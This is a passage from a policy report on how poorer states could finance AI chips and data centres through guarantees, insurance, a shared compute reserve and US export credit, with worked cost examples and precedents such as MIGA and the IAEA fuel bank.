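| First loss, up to $50 million | 50 | 30 | 50 |

First-loss cover appeals most to a cautious bank because it covers small losses in full. Partial risk cover suits a company whose main customer is the government, but it would do little for a bank that fears a fall in chip prices.

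Most of these products already exist. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) has handled guarantees for the whole World Bank Group since 2024. Its *All Guarantees* lists partial and full credit guarantees, risk-sharing, and cover for broken contracts. MIGA's guarantees last three to fifteen years, and occasionally twenty, as with one for a solar plant in Mozambique that MIGA (2026) announced in March. A five-year chip loan would be near the short end of that range.

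### Pricing a guarantee

A guarantor starts from its expected loss, the average it would lose over many similar loans:

expected loss = exposure × share covered × chance of default × share lost after default

A guarantee might cover 50 percent of a $100 million loan for AI chips. If the loan has a 20 percent chance of default over its life, and a default would leave 80 percent of the debt unrecovered because used chips resell for little, the guarantor's expected loss is $100 million × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or $8 million.

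This is a maximum, because the debt shrinks as the state repays. If default is equally likely in each of the five years, the debt at the time of default averages about $65 million and the expected loss is about $5 million.

The 20 percent and the 80 percent are assumptions, since there is no record of loans to poorer states for AI chips. The nearest evidence on default is in the IMF and World Bank's *Review of the Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026). About 5 percent of states rated at high risk have fallen into debt distress within two years. At that pace, about 12 percent would do so within five years. This makes 20 percent a cautious figure for a government, though perhaps not for a new data-centre company.

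The 80 percent loss looks pessimistic while old chips hold their price. But a lender may struggle to seize machines from a government, and under a multilateral AI agreement the lender could sell them only to an approved buyer.

To break even, the guarantor must charge a yearly fee equal to the yearly chance of default times the share of the debt lost in a default. Here that is 4 percent × 80 percent, or 3.2 percent of the debt it covers. Staff costs and a margin for bad years might raise the fee to 4 percent. IDA charges only 0.75 percent a year, plus some up-front fees for private borrowers, partly because the World Bank normally requires the host government to reimburse it for any payment it makes under the guarantee.

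The state's gain from a guarantee depends on how much the bank lowers its rate. If the bank halves the part of its rate that reflects risk, charging 8.5 percent instead of 12, the state saves $11.8 million in interest over five years. A 4 percent guarantee fee would offset $6.3 million of that saving, while IDA's fee would offset $1.2 million. A guarantee at full price therefore helps only if the bank had been charging more than the risk justified.

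The next table compares the guarantee with the other kinds of help, assuming that the guarantee carries IDA's fee, the state does not reimburse payouts, and the donor can borrow at 4 percent.

| Help with the $100 million system | State pays in total ($ million) | State saves ($ million) | Donor's expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 percent guarantee | 128.1 | 10.6 | about 4 |
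| Loan at 4 percent | 112.3 | 26.4 | about 10 |
| 40 percent subsidy | 83.2 | 55.5 | 40 |

The guarantee and the loan each save the state about $2.70 for every dollar they are likely to cost the donor, while the subsidy saves it about $1.40. But a state that cannot afford to repay $100 million, whatever the interest rate, needs the subsidy. A subsidy would also make a guarantee cheaper, because the bank would then lend only $60 million against the same machines.

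### How much lending a reserve can support

A guarantor does not need to hold cash for every loan, because most borrowers repay. In the example, each default costs the guarantor at most $40 million, so a reserve of $80 million would cover two defaults. If it backed five such loans, worth $500 million in total, the chance of three or more defaults would be about 6 percent.

A larger pool needs less reserve for each dollar lent. One $100 million loan for each of 70 poorer states would total $7 billion. A reserve of $760 million would cover nineteen defaults, and the chance of more than nineteen is again about 6 percent. Each dollar of reserve supports about $9 of lending in the large pool, compared with $6 in the small one.

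These odds assume that defaults are independent, which is the weakest part of the calculation. If a new generation of chips halved rental prices, every data centre in the pool would lose income at the same time, and the lenders' collateral would lose value too. A careful fund would hold more than $760 million or pay private insurers to take some of the risk.

The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) has issued more than $100 billion of guarantees since 1988 on $366 million of capital paid in by its members, according to the World Bank's *A Major Guarantee Milestone*. That ratio, about $270 of guarantees per dollar, overstates how much MIGA's paid-in capital can support on its own, because many of the guarantees have expired, private insurers carry almost 70 percent of the current exposure, and members have promised more capital if MIGA needs it.

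### What guarantees have achieved

Lenders and investors have rarely had to claim on MIGA's guarantees. According to a MIGA presentation, the agency has paid 11 claims on about 1,000 projects, and nine of those claims were for war and civil disturbance. MIGA also handled more than 180 disputes before they became claims. Host governments have a strong reason to settle, since they own part of MIGA and do not want trouble with the World Bank.

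That record is limited evidence of how guarantees for chip loans would perform. Most of MIGA's business has been political risk insurance. A government can prevent some political losses by honouring its contracts, but it has less control over whether a data centre finds enough customers. MIGA also chooses its projects carefully, so a fund that guaranteed loans to states that banks won't lend to would probably pay more claims.

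Evidence that guarantees bring in private money is weaker for the poorest countries. In 2017 IDA created its Private Sector Window, which uses guarantees, subordinated loans and similar tools to take on risks that investors will not. It had supported 288 investments in 50 countries by March 2024, according to IFC's *At the Frontiers of Finance* (2024), but this count does not separate out investments that would have gone ahead anyway.

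*Blended Finance in the Poorest Countries* (Attridge and Engen, 2019) estimated that each dollar from development banks and similar lenders came with 75 cents of private money in developing countries as a whole, but only 37 cents in low-income ones. These figures cover loans and shares as well as guarantees. At the low-income ratio, a $100 million project would need about $73 million of public money.

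The World Bank Group plans to more than double its yearly guarantees in Africa, to $6.4 billion by 2030, and expects those it issues over the next four years to bring in $23 billion of private capital, according to IFC's *World Bank Group to Double Guarantees for Africa* (2026). If the yearly total rises steadily, those guarantees will come to roughly $20 billion, so the target implies only a little more than a dollar of private capital for each dollar guaranteed.

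Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, is more optimistic about private money in general. He said in October 2026 that the availability of capital was "not really an issue" and that the bank had mobilised $112 billion the year before, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank's Banga Sees Less AI Funding Hesitation in Emerging Markets*. That total covers roads, bridges and many other projects across all developing countries. Private investors with plenty of money may still avoid a data centre in a low-income state.

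### Data centres that development banks have financed

The clearest case in poorer states is a loan to Raxio, a company founded in 2018 that builds data centres in African countries with few of them. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) signed the loan, worth up to $100 million, in March 2025. IFC's *Raxio DC* (2024) describes ten sites with a total capacity of 13.5 megawatts and a total cost of $293 million. The target countries were Uganda, Ethiopia, Tanzania, Mozambique, Angola, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

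The Early Warning System's *Raxio DC (IFC-48537)* (2024) lists three layers of financing for the project. The owners provide $88 million, subordinated lenders $40 million, and senior lenders $165 million. The subordinated lenders are repaid only after the senior lenders. If the project lost $120 million, the owners would lose all $88 million, the subordinated lenders would lose $32 million, and the senior lenders would lose nothing. The subordinated loan thus protects the senior lenders much as a first-loss guarantee would.

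IFC is providing the whole subordinated loan and up to $60 million of the senior debt. Up to $30 million of the subordinated loan is on concessional terms, with $23 million of that from IDA's Private Sector Window, according to Stears' *Technology Transaction Brief*. The other $7 million comes from a facility that Canada's government helped start, according to IFC (2026) and Impact Investor.

About a tenth of the money was therefore concessional, but not all of the rest was private. In 2023 Raxio had already arranged a debt facility of up to $170 million, including $110 million from the French development lender Proparco and a fund backed by several governments. Private interest may be growing, however. By July 2026 Raxio had more than $380 million in committed capital after its existing shareholders agreed to invest more, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Raxio Data Centres Cross $380M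 Committed Capital*.

Governments have also borrowed for data centres. According to Velasco and colleagues, Rwanda paid for shared government computing platforms with concessional loans from the World Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and set up its national data centre as a joint venture with Korea Telecom. In May 2026, IFC proposed up to $170 million for a data-centre company in the Philippines, long classed as lower-middle-income. Of this, $150 million would be long-term senior loans, according to IFC's *YCO Catalyst* (2026).

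Loans like Raxio's mainly finance buildings, power and cooling, which last for decades. Tenants bring their own machines and bear the risk of those machines ageing. Development banks have therefore learned a lot about lending for data centres in poorer states but very little about lending for AI chips. The sites are also small. Raxio's ten would together have less than a twentieth of the capacity of a single campus that received early IFC finance in Malaysia, a richer country.

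The World Bank's *Data Infrastructure for AI* (2026) proposes combining the World Bank Group's instruments. Governments would borrow cheaply to rent commercial computing, IFC would finance the companies that supply it, and MIGA would guarantee the governments' long-term purchase contracts. If a ministry promised to rent $10 million of computing a year for five years and then stopped paying, MIGA would compensate the company. A bank could therefore lend to the company against the contract without having to estimate the resale value of its chips.

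The group has studied 15 countries for this approach but has so far reported results only from Romania and Malaysia, neither of which is a poorer state. *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs* (2026) calls development banks' investment in AI "wide but thin" because they finance separate pieces, such as a pilot project or a data centre, rather than whole systems that a public service can use. A guaranteed purchase contract would help with that problem only if the ministry had a use for the computing.

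### Keeping lenders and borrowers careful

A guarantee creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A bank that expects to be repaid in full even if the borrower defaults has little reason to check whether a data centre has customers or reliable power.

Suppose a thorough check would cost the bank $1 million and, by improving the project, cut the chance of default from 20 percent to 10. Without a guarantee, the check saves the bank up to $8 million in expected losses. That saving falls to $4 million with 50 percent cover, so the bank still pays for the check, but to $800,000 with 90 percent cover, so the bank skips it. First-loss cover also weakens the bank's incentive to check when losses are small, because the guarantor bears them all.

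Partial cover is therefore the simplest remedy, though it leaves some banks unwilling to lend. Fees that rise with risk also help, because a borrower with a signed customer and a backup generator would pay less than one without them. IDA charges a flat 0.75 percent, so safer borrowers pay the same rate as riskier ones.

A third remedy is a counter-guarantee, in which the state promises to reimburse the guarantor. Even without such a promise, MIGA's founding treaty allows it to seek the money from the host government after paying a claim, according to MIGA's *Dispute Resolution*. A government that must repay has a good reason to keep the power on and honour its contracts.

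Under a full counter-guarantee, the poorer state must repay the guarantor for the whole loss, so it gains easier borrowing but no protection. If the borrower is a private company, the state takes on a risk it did not have before. The IMF and World Bank count state-guaranteed private debt as public debt, so a counter-guarantee could reduce what the state can borrow for other purposes.

A better division of risk would make the state responsible only for what it controls, such as permits, its own payments and compliance with safeguards. The guarantor would bear the cost of falling chip prices and weak demand.

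The contract should require the guarantor to pay the bank even if the state breaks the safeguards and its supplier switches off the machines. The guarantor should then recover the money from the state. The guarantor might want to refuse payment in such a case, but the bank cannot police safeguards, and it would charge more for the loan if someone else's fault could void the guarantee.

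## Insurance against lost access, damage and obsolescence

A credit guarantee pays the bank when the borrower stops repaying. It doesn't help a state that keeps repaying a loan on machines that have burned down or that a foreign government has switched off. Insurance can cover losses like these. In return for a regular fee, called a premium, the insurer pays the policyholder when an event named in the policy happens. If a fire destroyed the $100 million system, the insurer would pay the state, which could then clear its loan or buy new machines.

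### Which risks insurers can take

Insurers look for risks that meet three conditions. They should be able to measure the probability of a loss from past experience. Losses should be independent, so that premiums from many customers can pay for the losses of a few. The insured should have little control over the event, which limits moral hazard.

| Risk | Measurable? | Independent losses? | Outside the insured's control? |
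|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, flood, power failure | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, but less so if the state runs the grid |
| Expropriation, war, blocked payments | Roughly | Mostly | Yes for a foreign investor, often not for the state |
| Supplier state revokes an export licence or cloud access | No | No | Partly |
| Chips lose value faster than planned | Barely | No | Yes |

Physical damage is easier to insure than lost access or obsolescence. S&P Global's *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* expects that insurers will not be able to cover the largest sites in full, because a single location can hold property worth $20 billion to $30 billion. A $100 million system is at most 0.5 percent of that, so its size is no obstacle to full cover. Insurance Business' *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test* warns that imported equipment stored before installation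 can be left uncovered by both cargo and property policies. A state whose servers spend six months in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection would need cover specifically for that period.

Power and service failures suit parametric insurance, which pays a fixed sum when a measurement crosses a threshold, without the customer having to prove a loss. The American insurer AIG began selling such a policy for cloud outages in August 2026 (Willard, 2026, *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*). A policy like this might pay $50,000 for every hour of failure after the first eight. On a grid that fails one hour in five, a generator is a better purchase than insurance, because the premium would have to exceed the cost of the expected outages.

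### The price of cover against a cut-off

An insurer builds its premium from three parts:

premium = expected loss + costs + margin

The expected loss is the amount insured times the yearly probability of the event. Costs are mainly staff and commissions. The margin pays the insurer's owners for keeping capital ready for bad years.

Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each year that the supplier's government orders a cut-off that makes the $100 million system useless. The policy would then pay off the balance of the state's five-year, 12 percent loan. All these figures are invented, and the 3 percent is the least certain.

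In the first year, the expected loss is $3 million and costs might be $0.5 million. The margin depends on what else the insurer covers. If it has ten such policies and the cut-offs are independent, there is a 99.7 percent chance that no more than two customers will claim in a year. It can therefore hold $200 million of capital, or $20 million for each policy. If its owners want an extra 10 percent a year for putting that capital at risk, the margin is $2 million and the premium is $5.5 million.

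The cover shrinks as the state repays its debt. At the same rate of 5.5 percent of the debt, the state would pay $17.7 million in premiums over five years without a cut-off, nearly half as much as it pays in interest. It has a 14 percent chance of making a claim in that time. On average, the insurer would return about 55 cents of each dollar of premiums, so the policy is worth buying only if a sudden loss would hurt the state much more than a steady expense.

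Assuming a total loss is also pessimistic for a state that owns its machines. A revoked export licence stops new chips and spare parts from arriving, but the installed machines keep working unless someone can disable them remotely. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) gives a failure rate of roughly 9 percent a year for data-centre chips, based on Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. At that rate, about 62 percent of the state's chips would still be running after five years even if it could not repair or replace any. A state that rents computing could lose all of it in a day, but it would have no loan to repay.

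### When one decision cuts off every customer

The $5.5 million premium is calculated as if each cut-off were a separate event, but cut-offs caused by export rules seldom are. The short-lived American rule of January 2025 sorted almost every country into one of three groups, so a single amendment could have changed the terms for dozens of them.

If one decision would cut off all ten customers, the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion at once. It then needs $100 million of capital for each policy instead of $20 million, and the margin rises from $2 million to $10 million. The expected loss is still $3 million, but the premium rises to $13.5 million, more than the $12 million the state pays in interest that year.

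A bigger pool normally lowers the capital needed for each policy, but it doesn't help when a single decision triggers claims across the whole pool. The table compares two pools of 70 states, each with $100 million of cover.

| | 70 separate decisions | One decision for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout per year | $210 million | $210 million |
| Chance of a year without claims | 12% | 97% |
| Chance of claims above $600 million in a year | 0.5% | 3% |
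| Payout in the worst realistic year | about $600 million | $7 billion |

The 70 states would each pay $5.5 million a year, or $385 million in total. An insurer that saved every dollar would need eighteen years to collect $7 billion, and the cut-off has a 42 percent chance of happening before then.

Buying from two supplier countries that make their decisions separately would halve the largest payout, but cut-offs could happen twice as often. Passing the risk to reinsurers, who insure insurers, would help less than usual because they would all face the same claim. Since suppliers control whether a cut-off happens, a multilateral AI agreement could instead require each supplier state to place a deposit with a neutral fund and forfeit it if it cut off a compliant member. A deposit of $1 billion would cover only a seventh of the claims in the worst case, but it would discourage suppliers from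 cutting off access.

### Political risk insurers

Two public insurers already cover investments in poorer states against political risks. MIGA insures foreign investors and lenders against expropriation, war and civil disturbance, blocked currency transfers and broken government contracts. African Trade and Investment Development Insurance (ATIDI), which a group of African governments founded in 2001 with World Bank support, sells similar cover for its member countries and also insures against non-payment. Like MIGA, it can seek reimbursement from the government that caused a loss.

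Both insurers would suit a foreign company that builds a data centre in a poorer state and fears that the state will seize it or refuse to pay. MIGA is also moving beyond single projects. World Bank's *Portfolio of Guarantees Pushes MIGA's Total Issuance over $100 Billion* (2026) describes one agreement with a power company, under which MIGA can cover up to 23 renewable-energy and battery projects across three regions. A company building small data centres in ten countries could use the same arrangement. Polity (2026) lists digital connectivity among the targets of MIGA's planned expansion in Africa, but says the agency gave no details of its projects. Data centres are probably still a very small part of either insurer's business.

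This cover protects a foreign investor from the host government, but a state that fears losing its computing needs protection from the supplier's government. Insurers do cover cancelled export licences, but they generally sell that cover to the exporter, who would otherwise lose the sale. Such a policy would pay Nvidia or its bank the price of the undelivered chips, but the ministry that ordered them would still be without computing.

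Private insurers have begun to sell cover against some government decisions about AI. *Arbol launches parametric insurance for gov-imposed data center construction moratoriums* (Evans, 2026) reports that the New York insurer Arbol launched a parametric policy against official bans on data-centre construction in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Insurer Rolls Out Policy to Protect Data Centers Against Growing Backlash* (2026) ties the product to public opposition to data centres. The policy makes it more likely that someone would also quote a price for cover against an export cut-off. But an insurer cannot spread the risk of a decision by Washington or Beijing as it can the risk of local bans, which many councils and legislatures decide on independently.

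### Insuring the resale value of chips

Residual value insurance pays when an asset sells for less than a price agreed in advance. Airlines and their lenders have used it for aircraft. At the end of the third year, the state in the example still owes $46.9 million, and new hardware of equal performance would cost $30.2 million if the recent trend continued. If the state then defaulted and the machines sold for $30.2 million, a policy guaranteeing the lender $46.9 million would pay the $16.7 million difference.

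The market for insuring the resale value of AI chips is new and growing fast. Musselwhite (2026), in *USD.AI & Barker launch insured GPU loan coverage backed by Munich Re*, describes a March 2026 scheme in which the firm Barker predicts the resale price of the chips securing a loan. If the borrower defaults and the chips sell for less than predicted, Barker pays the difference, with backing from the German reinsurer Munich Re. Arbol added a parametric version in November, according to Willard (2026), in *Arbol launches parametric insurance for GPU residual value risk*.

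Nvidia wants insurance for loans backed by AI chips to become common, because easier loans help it sell chips. *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company is in early talks with insurers about covering lenders to smaller cloud companies, and has given at least one insurer its own data on how fast chips lose value. The article also quotes an insurance reporter who says many large insurers have already reached their limit for exposure to AI companies. Poorer states would be competing with American borrowers for the remaining cover.

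Nvidia may also carry part of the risk. In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced preliminary agreements with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for its customers. *AI chip financing*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a commitment that leased chips will keep at least 25 percent of their value. Nvidia says only that it "may provide" support for up to 25 percent of a deal, judged project by project, as quoted in Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026). A finance ministry should plan on this weaker version. Pinsent Masons also points out that any such promise would be made to the financiers, so a customer that leases the chips could not claim on it.

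Nobody has a long enough record to price this insurance well. 凤凰网's *英伟达与保险公司讨论AI芯片贷款保险 转移风险支撑5000亿美元融资* (2026) cites one research firm's estimate that a system of eight H100 chips still sells for about $320,000, roughly its original price. If the supply of computing catches up with demand, the firm thinks the system could lose a third of that value within a year and be worth about $30,000 after six years.

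Investors also disagree. According to Fortune (2025), Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing crash, estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro called such fears overstated. By Nvidia's figures, the price of a one-year H100 rental then rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which supports Alpine Macro's view so far. Banks and investors still put a lower value on the chips than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026).

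Better price data would make the risk measurable, but a new generation of chips would still cause losses on many policies at once. SemiAnalysis' *How to price a GPU loan* says there are few good indices of rental prices and no active market in derivatives (contracts whose value follows the price of something else). By September 2026 firms were trying out such contracts for computing, according to *GPU compute derivatives are put to the test* (Wong and Graham, 2026).

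Resale insurance is worth much more to a lender than to the state. A health ministry that runs its machines until they wear out loses nothing when their market price falls, because they can still do the same work. The state gains only if the cover leads a bank to lend, or to lend at a lower rate. A multilateral AI agreement would complicate the cover. An insurer that took over the chips would face the same limits as a lender on whom it could sell them to, and Pinsent Masons notes that export-control duties can be unclear when chips pass from one lessee to the next. The predicted resale price has to allow for both problems, or the insurer will pay for losses caused by the agreement's restrictions.

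### Disaster pools and pandemic bonds

States have pooled their insurance against natural disasters with some success. African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, has sold members parametric drought cover since 2014. It estimates crop losses from satellite rainfall data and pays when the estimate passes a threshold. Droughts in the Sahel and in southern Africa rarely happen in the same year, so the pool needs less capital than its members would need separately. A member must have an approved plan for spending any payout before it can buy cover.

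The weak point is that the formula may not match the real loss, a problem insurers call basis risk. When a severe drought hit Malawi in 2016, the model at first indicated no payout, partly because it assumed that farmers were growing a different variety of maize. After a review, the agency paid $8.1 million, months late.

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) had a more serious version of the same problem. It was meant to get money to the poorest countries quickly during an outbreak. Donors paid the premiums, and investors who bought the World Bank's pandemic bonds stood to lose their money if an outbreak met the conditions for a payout.

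The payout rules of the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) made its payment late. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists six conditions for a coronavirus payout, all of which had to hold at the same time: at least 250 cases, at least 250 deaths in developing countries, 20 or more deaths in each of at least two countries, a minimum share of confirmed cases, twelve weeks since the start of the outbreak, and exponential growth. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The growth condition first held on 31 March, the PEF allocated its money on 27 April, and the last transfers arrived by the end of September.

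The payment was also small, because the contracts capped it. The PEF had $425 million of cover in two classes. For a coronavirus, it could receive all $150 million of one class but only a sixth of the other's $275 million, for a total of $195.84 million. Divided among 64 countries, this averaged $3.1 million each. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums according to the World Bank, or $115 million according to Clarke (2020), in *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*. Clarke, who directed the Centre for Disaster Protection, explains that cover cost so much because the scientists involved thought a pandemic within three years was quite likely.

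The World Bank could reply that the poorest countries had only 0.62 percent of the world's reported cases when the PEF triggered, although countries that did little testing also reported fewer cases. Clarke adds that the World Bank's ordinary crisis fund had taken an average of 398 days to make its first payment, so even a late insurance payment was comparatively fast. The PEF's separate cash window worked better, sending $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo within days of each approval.

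Clarke proposes a simpler trigger and smaller, more frequent payouts. Pandemic Fund (2025) moved in that direction by making a WHO emergency declaration the main trigger for emergency financing, though its board still decides whether to pay. Insurance against losing access to computing could use an equally public event, such as an official notice revoking a licence or fourteen days without service. Both are much easier to check than the growth rate of an epidemic.

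### The uranium fuel bank

Even a prompt insurance payment would not restore a hospital's computing if no supplier would sell to the state. Supply assurance replaces the lost good itself, and the closest precedent is the IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A country that fears a political cut-off of fuel for its nuclear power plant may build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for weapons. The bank gives the country less reason to build one by providing a backup supply of fuel.

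Voluntary contributions funded the bank. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, on condition that others contributed another $100 million, according to The Astana Times. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan supplied the rest. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and the $150 million should cover at least 20 years of operation, according to the agency. The bank did not open until late 2019, after the agency had negotiated with the host country, arranged transport through Russia and China, and built a storage facility.

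The bank holds 90 tonnes, typically enough for one full load of a large reactor or three partial refuellings, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. The world has about 440 power reactors, so the bank could help one or two customers but not replace the market.

A state can draw on the bank only if its supply has failed because of exceptional circumstances and it cannot buy fuel commercially or get it any other way. It must also have a full inspection agreement in force, with no unresolved questions about diverted material, and pay the market price in advance. That payment lets the agency restock, so donors cover only the cost of keeping the reserve.

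The plant that stores the bank's uranium has received no requests for it since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank may discourage supply cut-offs, or the uranium market may work well enough without it; the lack of requests is consistent with both. Russia and the United Kingdom also offer back-up arrangements, which makes the bank's own effect even harder to isolate.

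### A reserve of computing

A stockpile of chips would work less well than the fuel bank. Low-enriched uranium keeps for decades, and the agency mainly has to recertify its 60 steel cylinders periodically. If the recent trend continues, $100 million of chips stored for three years would only match new hardware costing $30 million. During a shortage, storing chips would also prevent others from using them.

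The fund could keep a better reserve by renting its machines to ordinary customers who agree to give them up at short notice. At $2.74 an hour, renting 2,000 H100s for a year costs $48 million. If customers wanted a 20 percent discount (an invented figure) for the risk of interruption, keeping those chips on call would cost the fund $9.6 million a year.

A reserve of this kind can also handle simultaneous losses that would ruin an insurer. Suppose one decision cuts off 70 states with 2,000 chips each, and each state needs a tenth of its computing to keep hospitals, tax offices and other essential services running. Together they would need 14,000 chips, or seven full systems. Standby would cost about $67 million a year, or just under $1 million per state. That is far less than the $5.5 million premium, though the reserve would not repay anyone's loan.

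The machines must be somewhere the same decision cannot affect them. Spreading them over several countries protects against a host government that changes its mind, a cable failure or a war. It protects less well against the United States, whose export rules still apply to American chips in other countries. The US government would find it harder to stop machines already running in a country willing to keep them on than to block a new shipment, unless it could switch the machines off remotely. A reserve with both American and Chinese chips would be more secure, but every essential service would need testing on both.

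The legal form needs as much care. Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, describe pooled regional capacity and digital embassies, which extend data embassies from stored data to computing. They warn that such arrangements are not automatically cheaper or safer, and advise agreeing in advance what happens if laws conflict or a host invokes emergency powers. Bioni and colleagues want continuity clauses in access agreements and a preference for small, efficient models. Small models would help because a service that runs on ten chips is much easier to move than one that needs a thousand.

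As part of the reserve, each state could keep up-to-date copies of its models and data at two or three of the sites, at almost no cost. Without these copies, the emergency chips would sit idle while the state rebuilt its services.

### States that break their safeguards

No policy should pay a state that lost access because it broke its safeguards. Losing access is the main penalty for a breach. If a state secretly used its machines for a forbidden training run and the supplier then cut it off, a $100 million payout would cancel that penalty, and honest members would fund the payout through their premiums. The state also controls whether a breach happens, so this kind of loss fails the third condition for insurance. The fuel bank applies the same principle when it requires a clean inspection record.

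A supplier could abuse this exclusion by falsely accusing a state of a breach, and the state would lose both its computing and its insurance. An independent body, like the agency in Belfield's scheme, would therefore have to rule on the accusation within a fixed period, perhaps sixty days.

Until the ruling, the state could use the reserve, under monitoring, for essential services. The risk would be small, because the state would be renting a limited number of chips at someone else's site and the fund could stop the service within minutes. If the body found no breach, the insurer would pay in full and the fund could claim the supplier's deposit. If it found a breach, the state would lose access to the reserve and the insurer would pay it nothing.

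The policy also has to define a breach narrowly. A late report or a missing signature should lead to a fine or a deadline for correcting it. If every clerical error voided the cover, the states with the fewest administrators would be the most likely to lose it.

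## National export-credit programmes for AI

Export-credit agencies already lend, guarantee and insure on a large scale, whereas a reserve or an insurance pool under a multilateral AI agreement would have to start from nothing. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have such agencies. These agencies exist to promote their own country's exports, so a poorer state that borrows from one usually has to buy that country's machines.

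### How the agencies work

In the simplest arrangement, the export-credit agency lends to the foreign buyer but sends the money straight to the exporter, and the buyer repays the agency. More often, a commercial bank makes the loan and the agency guarantees it, or the exporter sells on credit and the agency insures the debt. If the buyer stops paying, the agency compensates the bank or exporter and takes over the claim. As Matray, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Geopolitics of Industrial Policy*, the buyer then owes the debt to a government, which can use diplomatic pressure to collect it.

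The chairman of the Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) says its core objective is to create and support jobs in America. That can suit a poorer state, since a ministry needs servers and an American company wants to sell them. But EXIM has a much stronger reason to check that the buyer will repay than that anyone will use the servers.

Foreign policy also affects who gets export credit. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council want the votes of the ten members that serve two-year terms. Matray and colleagues compared countries that won these seats with losing candidates that had drawn substantial support. Export credit from the permanent members rose while a country held its seat and fell back when it left. An improving economy could explain the rise but not the sudden fall.

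### How much poorer states rely on export credit

Outstanding trade credit in low-income countries averaged about 16 percent of a year's imports from 2015 to 2023, compared with 10 percent in high-income countries. Most of the credit to low-income countries was long-term, and official agencies supply nearly all long-term credit. In Angola, Cuba, Ethiopia and Sudan, long-term credit alone exceeded half of a year's imports. This credit builds up over several years, so it did not finance that share of any single year's imports.

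The figures for foreign debt are less certain. Matray and colleagues put trade credit at about 70 percent of low-income countries' cross-border loan debt in their introduction and at 82 percent later in the paper. Both figures count only debt owed to internationally active banks, which leaves out lending by institutions such as the World Bank, so export credit is a smaller, though still large, share of everything these countries owe abroad.

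China supplied almost all the long-term export credit that went to low-income countries between 2000 and 2021, but its share of the world total is much smaller. EXIM's *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition* estimates Chinese export credit at $23.5 billion in 2025, compared with $98.5 billion from countries that follow the OECD's rules. China's world share is smaller because much Western credit pays for purchases by richer customers, such as cruise ships and offshore wind farms. EXIM also leaves out China's cheapest loans when it can identify them.

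### The American programme

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. It promotes "full-stack" packages, in which American companies sell hardware, models, software and applications together. The US Export-Import Bank (EXIM) first supported the program through an existing programme that Congress created in 2019 to compete with Chinese export finance. On 21 May 2026 EXIM's board approved a dedicated ExportAI Initiative by three votes to none (Fang and Fu, 2026, *US Export Credit Agency Passes AI Initiative*).

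EXIM renamed the initiative ExportSI to match an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the federal government's vocabulary. The programme covers chips, servers, storage, networking, cooling and data-centre technology, as well as data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications.

EXIM offers insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for long-term ones. Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* suggests that the medium-term tools would suit purchases such as cloud or cybersecurity systems, and the long-term ones the construction of a data centre. A sale that includes advanced chips would involve several steps:

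1. American companies propose a package to the Commerce Department, whose first call for proposals ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026.
2. The department designates the technology, which qualifies it for EXIM's easier terms.
3. The department licenses the export of sensitive items such as Nvidia's advanced chips. Reuters reported in May that it must do this before anyone signs a financing deal.
4. EXIM assesses the borrower and must have a reasonable assurance of repayment.

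The easier terms mostly concern foreign content. EXIM has traditionally financed only the American part of a sale, up to 85 percent of the contract. This is a problem for AI hardware, since one Taiwanese company makes nearly all leading AI chips. Suppose $60 million of the $100 million system counts as American and the new rules allow another $20 million of foreign content. EXIM could then support $80 million instead of $60 million. EXIM's own illustration shows a similar gain of about a third. Exporters can also submit a simple statement of where the goods come from instead of detailed certificates.

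Other American rules could still put off poorer buyers. When EXIM makes a direct loan, or guarantees more than $20 million, goods sent by sea must travel on American-flagged ships. Chips can go by air, but generators and cooling equipment usually cannot. For loans to governments, EXIM requires a guarantee from the finance ministry, while some of its rivals accept an informal understanding that the state will pay. EXIM also generally cannot expand its total lending if its default rate passes 2 percent. The rate was only about 1 percent in September 2025, but the limit still gives EXIM a reason to avoid the riskiest borrowers.

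EXIM's page for ExportAI names no completed deals, and no poorer state is yet known to have bought AI computing through the programme. The closest case is a national data centre in Côte d'Ivoire, a lower-middle-income country. The American company Cybastion is supplying it with the help of an EXIM guarantee. EXIM (2026) gave the project an award on 4 May, before ExportAI began. The centre will store government data and run public services, but EXIM does not describe it as AI computing or give the size of the guarantee.

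EXIM (2026) says the initiative could unlock billions of dollars for AI exports. The bank has more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. That is many times the $7 billion that one system for each of 70 states would cost. But in 2025, EXIM approved only $5.1 billion of medium- and long-term credit for exports of all kinds.

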